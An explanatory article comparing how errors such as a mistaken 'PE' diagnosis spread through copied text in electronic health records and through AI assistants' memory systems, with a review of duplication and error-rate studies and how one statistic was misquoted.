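# Error propagation through persistent notes: medical records and AI agent memory

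## How do medical records and AI assistants carry notes forward?

Error propagation through persistent notes occurs when a mistake in one written record passes into later ones, where readers may take it for an established fact. The problem is familiar in medicine. Hospitals and clinics keep a patient's notes, test results, orders, medications and diagnoses in an electronic health record (EHR), and clinicians often reuse text from old notes when they write new ones. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now also store facts about their users and lessons from past tasks outside the underlying model, and read these notes again in later sessions. This store is usually called agent memory.

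### The "PE" case

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), a commentary for a US government website on patient safety, describes an error in a patient's record that misled hospital staff for years. A 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes came to an emergency department with new chest pain. The physician found "PE" listed under past medical history, where it means pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, so he suspected another one. After the first tests ruled out a heart problem, he ordered a CT scan of the chest to look for a clot. When he went to explain the scan, the patient told him that he had never had a pulmonary embolism or taken blood thinners.

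The physician checked the record and found that the false history went back several years and had also reached the problem list, the standing list of the patient's diagnoses. The first "PE" appeared in an entry from nearly a decade earlier, where it clearly meant "physical examination". A clinician had probably copied the letters and pasted them under past medical history by mistake, and others then repeatedly carried the history forward. The patient was not harmed, and the hospital added a statement to the record that he had never had a pulmonary embolism.

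Several people could have caught this earlier. The clinician who pasted the letters could have reread the section before signing. Anyone who carried the history forward or added the diagnosis to the problem list could have asked the patient, or looked for the records a real embolism would leave, such as a scan report or a prescription for a blood thinner. The emergency physician could have asked about the embolism before ordering the scan. A conversation with the patient eventually exposed the error, partly by luck, since the physician had gone to explain a test and had no particular doubt about the history.

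Copying in medical records goes back at least a century, but Hirschtick suspects that electronic copying makes such errors easier to pass on. A clinician with a pen had to write out "PE" and might have stopped to think about it. Clinicians who signed a paper note also took responsibility for everything above the signature, whereas those who click a mouse, in his view, vouch only for accurate copying and leave responsibility for the content with unnamed earlier writers.

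He was also not sure that the correction would hold. The embolism appeared in the record many times and the correction only once, so "the popular vote may carry the day" when the next clinician copies from an old admission note. He half-seriously suggested a medical-alert bracelet with a disclaimer on it. Every later "PE" traces back to the same slip, so fifty copies are no better evidence than one, but a reader who sees only the copies can't easily tell that they share a source.

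### What persists in a health record

Most of the writing in a hospital record is in progress notes, which are clinicians' dated accounts of a patient's condition and plan, usually written daily in hospital or at each visit elsewhere. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, examined 4,938 of these notes from two teaching hospitals in Seattle. The hospitals' template had sections for the reason for admission, events since the last note, current problems, allergies, medications, the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. It ended with an "assessment and plan", where the clinician interprets this information and sets out what to do next. The average note was 886 words long, with about 500 of them in the assessment and plan.

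Many people read these notes. Payne and colleagues counted about 16 views per note in a sample of 250 notes, by nurses, therapists and consultants among others. Writers also return to their own notes, which trainee doctors described as reminders to their "future selves" of what had happened and what they still had to do.

A progress note describes one day, while the problem, medication and allergy lists carry over from one visit to the next. Clinicians consult these lists so that they don't have to read years of notes. A false entry in one of them can therefore do more harm than the same error in an old note, which the next clinician may never open.

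Text in a medical note can be direct, copied or templated. The author types or dictates direct text, and duplicates copied text from elsewhere in the record. Copy-paste duplicates selected passages, while copy-forward starts the whole new note from an earlier one. The software fills in templated text automatically, for example the latest laboratory values. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three types using data from Epic, EHR software that labels the origin of every character. In the intensive care unit studied, copied text made up half of the trainees' notes.

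How text enters a note affects what happens to an error in it. Copied text stays the same until someone edits it, while templated text can be refreshed from its source. *Problem-oriented documentation* describes a toolkit for Epic that uses a macro, a short command that the software replaces with current data, to bring each diagnosis into the note along with the clinician's overview, the plan and the related orders. With a tool like this, a false diagnosis on the problem list could appear in every new note without anyone copying it, but once someone corrects the list, the next refresh brings in the correction. Correcting the list doesn't change copied text or notes that clinicians have already signed.

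### How an assistant's memory works

A language model, the program that generates an assistant's replies, retains nothing by itself from one conversation to the next. It works from its context, the text it receives for the current reply. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore defines agent memory as a repository outside the model. The surrounding software changes the text the model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged.

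Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions in passing that a project deadline has moved to September. In the first step, extraction, a language model reads the conversation and picks out what seems worth keeping. The system then stores the new deadline as a memory entry, typically a line or a short file of plain text with some details attached, such as a date. When the user later asks for help with a schedule, the system selects stored entries for that task, a step called retrieval. Many systems compare the meaning of the request with that of each entry, and some also favour entries that are recent or rated important. The system inserts the selected entries into the context next to the user's request, and the model writes its answer from both.

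Luo and colleagues distinguish the repository from the part of it that the system retrieves at a given moment. An entry, whether correct or false, has no effect unless the system retrieves it.

The remaining steps are update and deletion. If the deadline moves again, the system should replace the old entry, and if the user asks it to forget the project, it should remove the entry. Some systems also rewrite, merge or summarise their entries in bulk, which is called consolidation. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents one such feature for developers. A "dream" is a background job that reads an existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and contradicted entries replaced with the latest value. It leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can inspect the new one and discard it if needed.

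### Four kinds of memory

Products differ a good deal in what they store. As of late 2026 there are roughly four kinds, and a single product may combine several.

The most familiar kind is a set of saved facts about the user. ChatGPT began with a plain list of "saved memories", launched in April 2024, which according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* depended on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such a request, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary leaves out some of what the system can draw on. They can also return to the old list where that option is available. Claude saves separate, short topics during the conversation, and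 the user can open, edit or delete each one. A correction to a topic, and presumably a mistake in one, applies in every later conversation.

A second kind searches past chats and needs no list of facts. On Claude's paid plans, a user can ask what an earlier conversation covered, and the software searches the old chats for relevant passages. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each search appears as a step in the conversation and that citations link back to the original chats. Of the four kinds, this one stays closest to the source record, the original evidence behind a note or entry. Users of Google's Gemini assistant can also have it take past chats into account.

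Programming agents often write files for themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software work, keeps a folder for each project with an index and one file per memory. By Anthropic's account, it records the user's role, preferences and corrections, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. At the start of every session, the agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less. It opens the memory files only when it needs them. The software adds the time of writing to properly formatted files so that the agent can later judge how current they are, and the user can edit everything as ordinary text. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a similar folder, though OpenAI's *Memories* advises users not to rely on editing it by hand.

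The last kind is stored task experience, a record of what an agent tried and how it turned out. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* describes such a service for developers on Amazon's cloud platform. When the service detects that a task has ended, it condenses the interaction into an "episode" with the situation, the intent, an assessment of the outcome and a justification. In one of Amazon's examples, an agent hit an error while deploying software and worked around it. The service then compares episodes and writes "reflections", general lessons such as which combinations of tools tend to work. At the start of a new task, the agent can search for the most similar episodes and lessons. Anthropic's dreams do something comparable. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists recurring mistakes and common workflows among the patterns that dreams extract from past sessions.

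Each stage takes the text further from the events, since an episode summarises one log and a reflection summarises several episodes. Depending on the developer's settings, AWS's reflections can also draw on many users' sessions, so a wrong lesson from one user's session can reach other users.

Most of these have rough medical counterparts. Saved facts resemble the problem list, an agent's files resemble the trainee's reminders to a future self, and chat search resembles leafing back through the chart. Task experience is the exception, because it has more in common with a ward's rules of thumb than with anything in a single patient's record.

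### Three types of error

Both kinds of notes can be wrong in three ways. An error of omission leaves out something true, an error of commission states something false, and a temporal error states something that was once true but no longer is. These terms follow Grattan and colleagues, who compared copied text in intensive care notes with orders, medication records and scan reports.

| Type | In a medical record | In an assistant's memory |
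|---|---|---|
| Omission | The medication record shows an order for the antibiotic ampicillin every four hours, but the plan in the note leaves it out. | A user mentions a gluten allergy, but the memory contains no trace of it. |
| Commission | The note has "holding quetiapine" (a psychiatric drug), but the patient is still receiving it. | A user names two friends, Linda and Joseph, but the system stores "Mark". |
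| Temporal | The note has the team "stopping dobutamine" (a heart drug), but the team has since restarted it. | A user has flown home from Singapore, but the assistant still recommends takeaway food there. |

The medical examples come from Grattan and colleagues. The mix-up over the friends' names is an illustration from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory systems. In it, the assistant had brought up the wrong name, and the user had just given the right one. OpenAI used the Singapore case to explain why it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory.

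The allergy example results from a deliberate default. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health unless the user turns that setting on, and Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will then remember. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but an EHR has a separate list for allergies because omitting one can be dangerous, and a user who asks for recipes may not realise that the assistant has no such list.

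Commission and temporal errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. Grattan and colleagues classified one copied statement, "No new imaging", as an error of commission, although it came from a note two days old and may well have been true then. By their own definition, it could have counted as a temporal error. Payne and colleagues found a clearer temporal error in a plan that still included "will obtain MRI" the day after the scan, with the results elsewhere in the same note. The distinction is still useful because a date helps readers spot temporal errors but not errors of commission. A reader who sees that an entry about Singapore is three months old has a reason to doubt it. The "PE" entry was false from the first day, and its age may have made it look more established.

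### The note without the evidence

In both settings, a writer condenses evidence into a note, and a later reader sees the note but not the evidence. The emergency physician saw only two letters, and a model that recommends restaurants in the wrong country has only a line of text about the user's location.

Chen and colleagues put the assistant's side of this into a formula. Let *D* be the conversation, *E* extraction, *U* updating, *R* retrieval and *A* the assistant that answers a question *q*. Then, slightly simplified:

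*M* = *U*(*E*(*D*))

answer = *A*(*R*(*M*, *q*), *q*)

*M* is the memory. The conversation *D* does not appear in the second line, so it can affect the answer only through *M*. If extraction changed the name Joseph to Mark, neither retrieval nor the answering model has anything to check the name against. In a fuller version, updating also receives the conversation and could correct a mistake in extraction, but retrieval and answering still don't receive it. The same two lines would also describe a clinician who works from yesterday's note, with the patient and the test results in place of *D*.

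The clinician can usually get back to *D*, though. The emergency physician asked the patient, and the decade-old note was still available. An assistant can also ask its user, if something prompts it to, but the old conversation may be gone. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic states that Claude's memory entries remain after the conversation behind them expires or is deleted by the user. Anthropic's older design, still available on its Enterprise plans, removed deleted conversations from the memory. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files. A user who finds a false entry after the source conversation is gone may be unable to trace where it came from.

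Some products let the reader trace a note to its source. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, including the past chat or saved memory that contributed to it, though OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete. Codex keeps supporting evidence from earlier sessions next to its summaries. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has the strictest system of the three. It stores each fact about a software project with citations to the code that supports it, and checks those citations against the current version of the code before using the fact. GitHub states that Copilot uses only the facts that pass. Copilot can run this check because the evidence is in a file that it can reopen at any time. There is often no such file for a user's deadline or the city the user is in this week, so an assistant can check those facts only by asking the user.

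## How much of a medical record is copied, and why?

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found that 50.1% of the words in patient notes at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, repeated text already in the same patient's notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* covers every electronic note that staff wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, a total of 104 million notes and about 33 billion words on nearly two million patients. A reader who wants to trace a statement in a medical record to its source may therefore have to get past many copies of it.

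The median record was 4,285 words long, but some were so long that the mean was over half the length of *Hamlet*. The researchers estimated that a physician who sees ten typical patients in a day would have to review at least 85 single-spaced pages across 691 notes.

### Ten words at a time

To find the copies, Steinkamp and colleagues checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note. If the same ten words had appeared in the same order in an earlier note on that patient, or earlier in the same note, the program marked all ten as duplicated.

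Suppose a heart patient's note on Monday reads "The patient walked the corridor twice today without any chest pain or breathlessness. Repeat scan tomorrow." On Tuesday the clinician copies it and changes the last sentence to "Discharge home today." The first thirteen words contain four ten-word runs that match Monday's note, so the program marks all thirteen as duplicated and the last three as new, making Tuesday's note 81% duplicate. If the clinician also changes "twice" to "once", every ten-word window contains at least one changed word, and the score drops to zero. The same edit would lower the score much less in a long passage, because the words on either side of it would still form matching runs.

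The method also misses paraphrases and summaries, so the researchers think their figure is too low. But it can overcount too. A template might put "alert and oriented, in no acute distress, lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally" into every examination, and the program would count the second appearance as duplicated even if the clinician had examined the patient again and found the same thing. It also can't distinguish a repeated fact that still holds from one that is out of date.

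Every type of note contained duplicated text. It made up most of the text in physicians' progress notes and nurses' care plans, which have to be comprehensive and rewritten at least daily. Notes on single events, such as a phone call or an operation, contained less. In records with many notes, the duplicated share approached 60%.

Of the duplicated text, 54.1% matched the author's own earlier writing and 45.9% matched someone else's. So nearly half may have passed from one writer to another, and the second writer may have had no first-hand knowledge of what it described. The split is approximate. The program treated the most recent note with the same text as the source. If one doctor wrote a sentence, a colleague copied it and the first doctor copied it back, the program counted the colleague as the source. Shared templates also produce matches between people who never read each other's notes.

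The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of that rise may come from the collection starting in January 2015, because a passage that a clinician copied from a 2014 note would count as new. This shouldn't matter much for hospital notes, which are usually copied from the previous day's note, but it could matter for patients who visit a clinic once or twice a year. The hospitals also switched to different EHR software after 2017. Duplication probably did grow, since other hospitals and clinics show the same trend, but the size of the increase is less certain.

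### Why the percentages differ

The best evidence on the longer trend comes from a university health system in Portland, Oregon, which used the same EHR software throughout. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from office visits between 2009 and 2018. The median note grew by 60%, from 401 words to 642. They measured redundancy as the proportion of words that appeared in the same order in a note and the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. They scored only notes that had a previous note to compare, which avoids the problem with the start of the Pennsylvania data.

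Using a statistical model, Rule and colleagues estimated that a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes 26% longer than those of a similar colleague who joined in 2005, but they could not explain the difference. Trainees also wrote longer notes than other clinicians, but their notes were 7 percentage points less redundant, so longer notes aren't always more repetitive.

Both of these studies infer copying from matching text, whereas Epic's character labels record it directly. In the Portland clinics in 2018, authors typed 29.4% of the average note and copied 14.7%, and the other 55.9% came from templates. Hospital notes contain more copying. ECRI (2017), a US patient-safety organisation, summarised an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which clinicians typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the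 copied share of trainees' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

The Portland notes were 58.8% redundant, although clinicians had copied only 14.7% of the text. Templates probably explain the difference, since they can insert the same headings, standard findings and medication lists at every visit. The redundancy figure alone could therefore lead a reader to blame copy-paste for a lot of text that nobody had pasted. Text can also be copied without being redundant. *How Original*, a conference report on the same 23,630 hospital notes, counted text from imaging results as copied. That includes a scan report that a doctor pastes into a note for the first time, which the ten-word window would count as new because no earlier note contains it.

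Even two methods that look for matching text can give different results for the same sentence. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* gives the example "Pt developed abd pain and acute cholecystitis" (the patient developed abdominal pain and sudden inflammation of the gallbladder). Moving "acute" before "abd pain" produces a version that is 100% identical to the original by shared words, but 73% identical when word order counts. The ten-word window would find no match because the sentence has only seven words.

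| Study | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues | Ten words in a row that match any earlier text in the patient's notes | 50.1% of all words, 2015–2020 |
| Rule and colleagues | Words in the same order as in the same author's last note | 58.8% in the median clinic note, 2018 |
| Payne and colleagues | Overlap with the previous day's note | 66% in the median hospital note, 2016–2017 |
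| Rule and colleagues | Text that the software logged as copied | 14.7% of the average clinic note, 2018 |
| ECRI | Text that the software logged as copied | 46% of a typical hospital note |

These figures can't be ranked or averaged. They also come from different mixes of notes, and the Pennsylvania figure pools all the words, which gives long notes more weight. A change over time within one study is more informative, as long as the method and software stay the same.

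### Why clinicians copy

Corby (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, reported on interviews with 22 clinicians and medical students at the same university in Portland. Many copied to save time, and one senior clinician called the tools "a survival mechanism". Another copied more on busy days. The intensive care data only weakly support this pattern. On days with more notes to write, trainees used templates noticeably more but copied only very slightly more.

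It is also unclear how much time copying saves overall. Grattan and colleagues cite outpatient research in which copying did not help clinicians finish their records sooner. But clinicians who are already behind may copy more, so this finding doesn't prove that copying is slow.

If clinicians copy because writing takes too long, drafting notes faster might reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments that introduced a tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. But clinicians chose when to use the tool, so the two groups of notes may have differed anyway. The researchers also did not check whether the drafts were accurate.

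Billing is another reason, because what a clinician in the United States earns for a visit depends partly on what the note documents. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at a teaching hospital and spent about 100 hours watching them work. One surgeon told them that a good note "meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had built the department's templates to satisfy every rule, including one that counted a skin examination only if it was listed separately. A surgeon also complained that the hospital's coders, who translate notes into billing codes, insisted on details that the surgeon was fairly sure nobody required.

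Lawyers may also read a note years later. According to Corby, fear of liability was one reason clinicians spent so long on documentation. That fear encourages them to write complete notes, which copying makes easy, but signing text they haven't checked is also a legal risk. One of the senior clinicians thought that people should sign only their own work.

The best argument for copying is probably continuity. Much of the history of a patient with several chronic diseases stays true between visits, and the next clinician needs it. Interviewees who followed such patients relied on copying tools, while those in emergency medicine, who mostly see new patients, tended not to. One interviewee called copy-forward "the backbone" of hospital notes. Pasting also preserves the exact wording of a radiologist's report, which a clinician might get wrong when retyping or dictating it. At the Seattle hospitals,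 clinical leaders told Payne and colleagues that the notes served as a collective memory and saved people from "reinventing the wheel", and nurses preferred detailed notes. *Copy-Pasting in Patients’ Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)* cites an older survey in which 80% of physicians agreed that copying had improved the account of a patient's hospital stay, and 82% wanted copying to continue.

All of this assumes that someone edits the copy. Lee and colleagues watched a resident, a doctor in specialist training, who had recorded in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, while text from the previous day's note still listed it as in place. The resident found it "quite tedious" to check and edit this every time. The researchers distinguish "passive acceptors", who leave small errors alone, from "active editors", who correct them and write their own summaries. Surgeons who normally edited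 carefully let more errors pass on busy shifts. One surgeon saw a wound described in a note as "closed with staples" and knew this was false, but had no time to correct it or tell the note's author.

Corby's interviewees had volunteered, and their institution was discussing whether to restrict or ban the copying tools, so some may have wanted to defend the tools. Still, all acknowledged that copying can add errors, and many called it a "necessary evil". Some said it distressed them to sign notes they had not had time to review properly.

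### Did simpler billing rules shorten the notes?

A 2021 change to US billing rules offers a partial test of the billing explanation. Under the old rules, payment for an office visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the note recorded. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, which describes a similar 2023 reform for emergency care, says the old numerical standards encouraged copy-paste and "rote box-checking". According to *Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Payment for Office/Outpatient Evaluation and Management (E/M) Visits* (2021), a fact sheet from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, history and examination would no longer determine the payment level. Clinicians would instead choose it by the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent. If the old rules were the main reason notes were long, notes should have become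 shorter after the change.

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) found no change in the overall length of notes or in the amount of text from any source, such as typing or copying. The share of visits billed at the highest level rose by 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 24%. The data covered only the first four months after the guidelines changed, and one of the study's authors suggested in an article for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, that clinicians might need longer to change writing habits built up over years.

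In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) used data from 1.7 billion outpatient notes in Epic, their employer's software. The average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the average time clinicians spent writing it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, and the organisations whose notes shrank had also reduced their use of copying and of tools that pull in text from elsewhere in the record.

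The reform may have contributed little to the time saved. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, a study of 18,392 physicians in four specialties, found that writing time was already falling slightly before 2021, and that the later reductions were between 7 and 16 seconds. Physicians may still have found the work easier. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 87 primary care physicians in San Francisco, and 84% reported less time and effort on the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms that the old rules had rewarded. Their measured writing time fell by only about 4%, and the physicians who felt the most relief had not saved the most time.

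Billing could still be a cause of long notes. The new rules applied across the country at once, so there is no comparison group, and notes might have grown faster without them. The rules also removed a reason to add text but gave no one a reason to delete unnecessary sections already in templates or in notes that clinicians copy forward every day, and removing those sections takes effort. Some clinicians may also not know what the rules now require. During Lee and colleagues' fieldwork in 2024 and 2025, some surgeons still wrongly believed that certain services required a note organised by body system.

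### Overload and scatter

Long, repetitive notes cause information overload, where the fact a reader needs is in the record but there is too much text to search. The opposite problem is information scatter, where the notes are short but the facts are spread across many of them. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that clinicians copy partly to avoid scatter. EHR software is generally designed for each author to write a separate document for every visit or hospital day, so the easiest way to keep a patient's whole history in one place is to copy the old note and add to it.

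They measured scatter as the number of notes that a clinician would have to open to read 500 new words:

scatter = 500 / average number of new words per note

A telephone note contained 42 new words on average, so a reader would need about 12 of them to find 500 new words. An admission note contained 798, so one was enough. Most types of note had either a lot of duplication or a lot of scatter. Progress notes repeated a great deal but kept the information together, while telephone notes repeated little but spread the information across many notes. Operative reports had little of either, since each is a long account of one event that nobody needs to update the next day.

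The researchers therefore warn, plausibly, that an outright ban on copying could make scatter worse. For example, if a patient reacts badly to a drug on the second day of a ten-day stay, copy-forward can keep the reaction in the note through day ten. Without it, someone has to retype the warning every day, or a doctor who arrives on day ten has to know to open the note from day two.

However, the measurements don't test this, because the study compared types of note with different purposes and nobody in it stopped copying. The formula also counts only new words, so deleting all the copied text would leave the scatter score unchanged, even though the doctor on day ten would have to open more notes. The researchers call for a better measure.

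Their preferred alternative is a shared document that the whole team edits in place, with a history of every change. This would remove much of the reason for copying, but few hospitals had adopted such systems by 2022. As with the problem list, a single correction or mistaken edit would reach every later reader.

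## How often is copied text wrong, and does it harm patients?

The duplication figures leave little doubt that copying is common. The evidence that copied text contains errors is fairly good, although the most detailed count comes from a single intensive care unit, where nobody checked whether typed text had fewer errors. The evidence that copying injures patients is much weaker. Individual cases suggest that it can contribute to serious harm, but no reliable figures show how often. One figure in circulation, 35% of diagnostic errors, is a misquotation.

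### Three errors per note

Grattan and colleagues collected 60,127 progress notes from 2017 to 2022 in a medical intensive care unit at a teaching hospital in Portland. They used this large set only to measure length and copying. The median resident note grew by 21% over the period, to 11,092 characters, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior physicians wrote much shorter notes, and the copied share of their text did not change.

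To count errors, the researchers randomly sampled 180 notes that residents wrote in 2022. They excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day, so it was unclear which team was responsible for any error. A single reviewer read the remaining 173, with the copied text highlighted and all typed or templated text hidden. The reviewer compared the copied statements with scan reports, laboratory results, medication records, consultants' recommendations and signed orders from the 24 hours before the author last revised the note, and counted each mismatch as an error.

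There were 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the 173 notes (86%) had at least one.

| Type of error | Number | Share of all errors | More common in notes with more copied text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | 61% | No |
| Commission | 143 | 28% | No |
| Temporal | 58 | 11% | Yes, slightly (ρ = 0.22) |

Most of the errors (450) were in the assessment and plan, the part other clinicians are most likely to act on. Of these, 86 were in a daily safety checklist that covers items such as feeding, pain relief and protection against blood clots. Another 41 concerned the ventilator. One note gave a target for the size of each breath that conflicted with two orders from the previous day.

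The other 71 errors were in the review of scans. The reviewer found none in the physical examination, although 76% of the notes contained copied text there. In 10% of the notes, the whole examination came from another author. The lack of errors probably reflects the method, because no order or laboratory result can confirm what a doctor heard through a stethoscope. The same applies to what patients said about their symptoms. The researchers therefore think they missed some errors, though they may also have counted a few too many where an order came shortly after the author signed the note.

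The omissions are the hardest errors to blame on copying. If the plan leaves out an antibiotic, the resident may have copied yesterday's plan without updating it, but someone who typed the whole plan could have forgotten the drug too. And because the typed text was hidden, a reviewer could have counted a drug as missing when the resident had typed "ampicillin started" under the copied plan. Without the omissions, 201 errors remain, or a little over one per note, which is still a lot for a document that other staff rely on every day.

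### Does more copying mean more errors?

If copying produces errors, notes with more copied text should contain more of them. The researchers tested this with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. They found no relationship between the copied share of a note and errors of omission or commission. Notes with a larger copied share did tend to have more temporal errors, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.22). Squaring ρ suggests that the ranking by copied text accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking by temporal errors.

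Temporal errors were also slightly more common the longer the patient had been in hospital (ρ = 0.15), and less common in notes with more templated or typed text. The last two results add little, because the copied, templated and typed shares add up to 100%, so more of one means less of the others.

Still, temporal errors are the type one would expect copying to cause. A statement such as "stopping dobutamine" may be correct when a doctor first writes it, but it becomes more likely to be false each day someone copies it forward unedited.

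The lack of a correlation for the other two types doesn't show that copying had no effect on them. Every note in the sample contained copied text, so there were no copy-free notes to compare with. In the middle half of the notes, copied text made up between 42% and 67% of the note. A sample of 173 could also easily miss a small effect.

The larger gap is that the reviewer never checked the typed text. The figures imply, very roughly, one error for every 350 words of copied text, but without an equivalent figure for typed text, the study can't show that copying is less accurate than typing. Copying could even be more accurate for some kinds of information. In their systematic review, *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) note that making clinicians retype information may lead to more errors. A fairer test would have reviewers check copied and typed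 statements from the same notes without knowing which are which.

Other limits make the exact error rate uncertain. The single reviewer knew that all the visible text was copied, and there was no second reviewer to show how often another person would have agreed. Treatment in intensive care can also change several times a day, so a copied plan probably goes out of date faster there than in a clinic. Grattan and colleagues report an error rate three times that of an earlier study, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the setting and method. They did not assess the clinical significance of the errors, so nobody knows how many of the 521 affected a patient's treatment.

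### Five cases out of 190

In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) started instead from diagnoses that clinicians had missed and looked for copying among the causes.

The data came from two large US health systems, one private and one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and covered 212,165 primary care visits between October 2006 and September 2007. A computer search flagged patients who had an unplanned hospital admission or came back for further care within 14 days of a visit. Physicians then read 1,343 of the flagged records, plus 614 others for comparison. They counted a diagnostic error only if the information available at the first visit should have led the clinician to the right diagnosis or to further tests. They found 190 such errors, and a second physician confirmed each one. Most of the missed conditions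 were common, such as pneumonia and heart failure.

In 7.4% of these cases, the clinician had copied earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. The researchers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of those cases. The paper gives only the percentages, but it is easy to recover the numbers behind them:

7.4% of 190 ≈ 14 cases with copied notes

35.7% of 14 ≈ 5 cases in which copying mistakes contributed

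5 / 190 ≈ 2.6% of all the diagnostic errors

Five cases are too few to estimate either figure precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 6% for the 2.6% and about 13% to 65% for the 35.7%.

Copying was a minor factor in this sample compared with the others the researchers recorded. More than one factor could apply to the same case. Problems with taking the patient's history contributed to 107 of the errors, and problems with ordering tests to 109. Failure to review earlier notes contributed to 29, nearly six times as many as copying mistakes did.

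It is also uncertain whether copying caused the five errors. One reviewer assessed the causes of each case knowing how it had turned out, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. When a second reviewer independently assessed a tenth of the cases, the two agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong in the diagnostic process (kappa 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper does not describe the five cases, so readers can't tell what the clinicians copied or whether any patients suffered lasting harm.

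The researchers also did not report how often clinicians copied notes in visits where the diagnosis was right, so the 7.4% figure is hard to interpret. Tsou and colleagues cite a separate study of 239 outpatient notes, 10.8% of which contained copied material. The two percentages come from different clinics and probably use different definitions of copying, but comparing them gives no reason to think that copying was unusually common in the cases with errors.

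On the other hand, the 2.6% could be too low for present-day medicine. The visits took place in 2006 and 2007, and clinicians now copy much more. The 14-day search was also more likely to catch acute illnesses than slower diseases such as cancer, where clinicians might copy the same history from visit to visit for months.

### How 2.6% became 35%

Dean (2018) described this study very differently in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, a commentary on PSNet, the government website that also published the "PE" case. According to Dean, the researchers identified 190 diagnostic errors, and expert review attributed more than 35% of them to copy-and-paste mistakes. That would be about 68 errors, but the actual number was 5.

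The percentage is genuine, but Dean applied it to all 190 cases instead of the 14 with copied notes. Dean's commentary also strengthened the causal claim. Singh and colleagues judged that copying mistakes had contributed to the errors, many of which had several causes, while Dean wrote that the errors "could be attributed to" copying.

The original wording makes this an easy mistake. The relevant sentence gives the 7.4% first, continues with "of these cases", and ends with copying mistakes contributing to "more than one-third (35.7%) of errors". Anyone who reads only the end of the sentence will miss that the 35.7% applies only to those 14 cases. The paper's abstract does not mention copying, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. But Dean also cited the review by Tsou and colleagues, whose abstract gives the correct figure, 2.6%.

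Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, repeated the wrong version, citing Dean for the claim that the study had attributed 35% of 190 diagnostic errors to copying mistakes. The American Medical Association's news article *Copy, paste, repeat* also quoted the 35.7%, but specified that it concerned patients whose charts had copied notes. The figure lost its denominator in some retellings, much as the letters "PE" lost the context that showed what they meant.

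Dean's argument doesn't depend on the incorrect 35% figure. She acknowledged that only two studies had linked copying to patients' outcomes, and called for more research. But a hospital that believed the figure might focus mainly on copying to prevent missed diagnoses, even though Singh and colleagues found far more problems with history-taking and tests.

### What the systematic review concluded

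Tsou and colleagues searched for research published between January 2010 and January 2015, along with relevant older work, and included 51 publications. They concluded that evidence of a direct risk to patients "remains sparse, with significant study limitations", although they wrote the review to support a set of safety recommendations and so had some reason to emphasise the dangers. Some of the studies did not define copying.

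They found only two studies that connected copying with clinical outcomes, one by Singh and colleagues and one on diabetes. In their discussion, they still described the Singh study as demonstrating "a causative link". That claim is too strong, because the evidence was a retrospective judgement about five cases with no comparison group.

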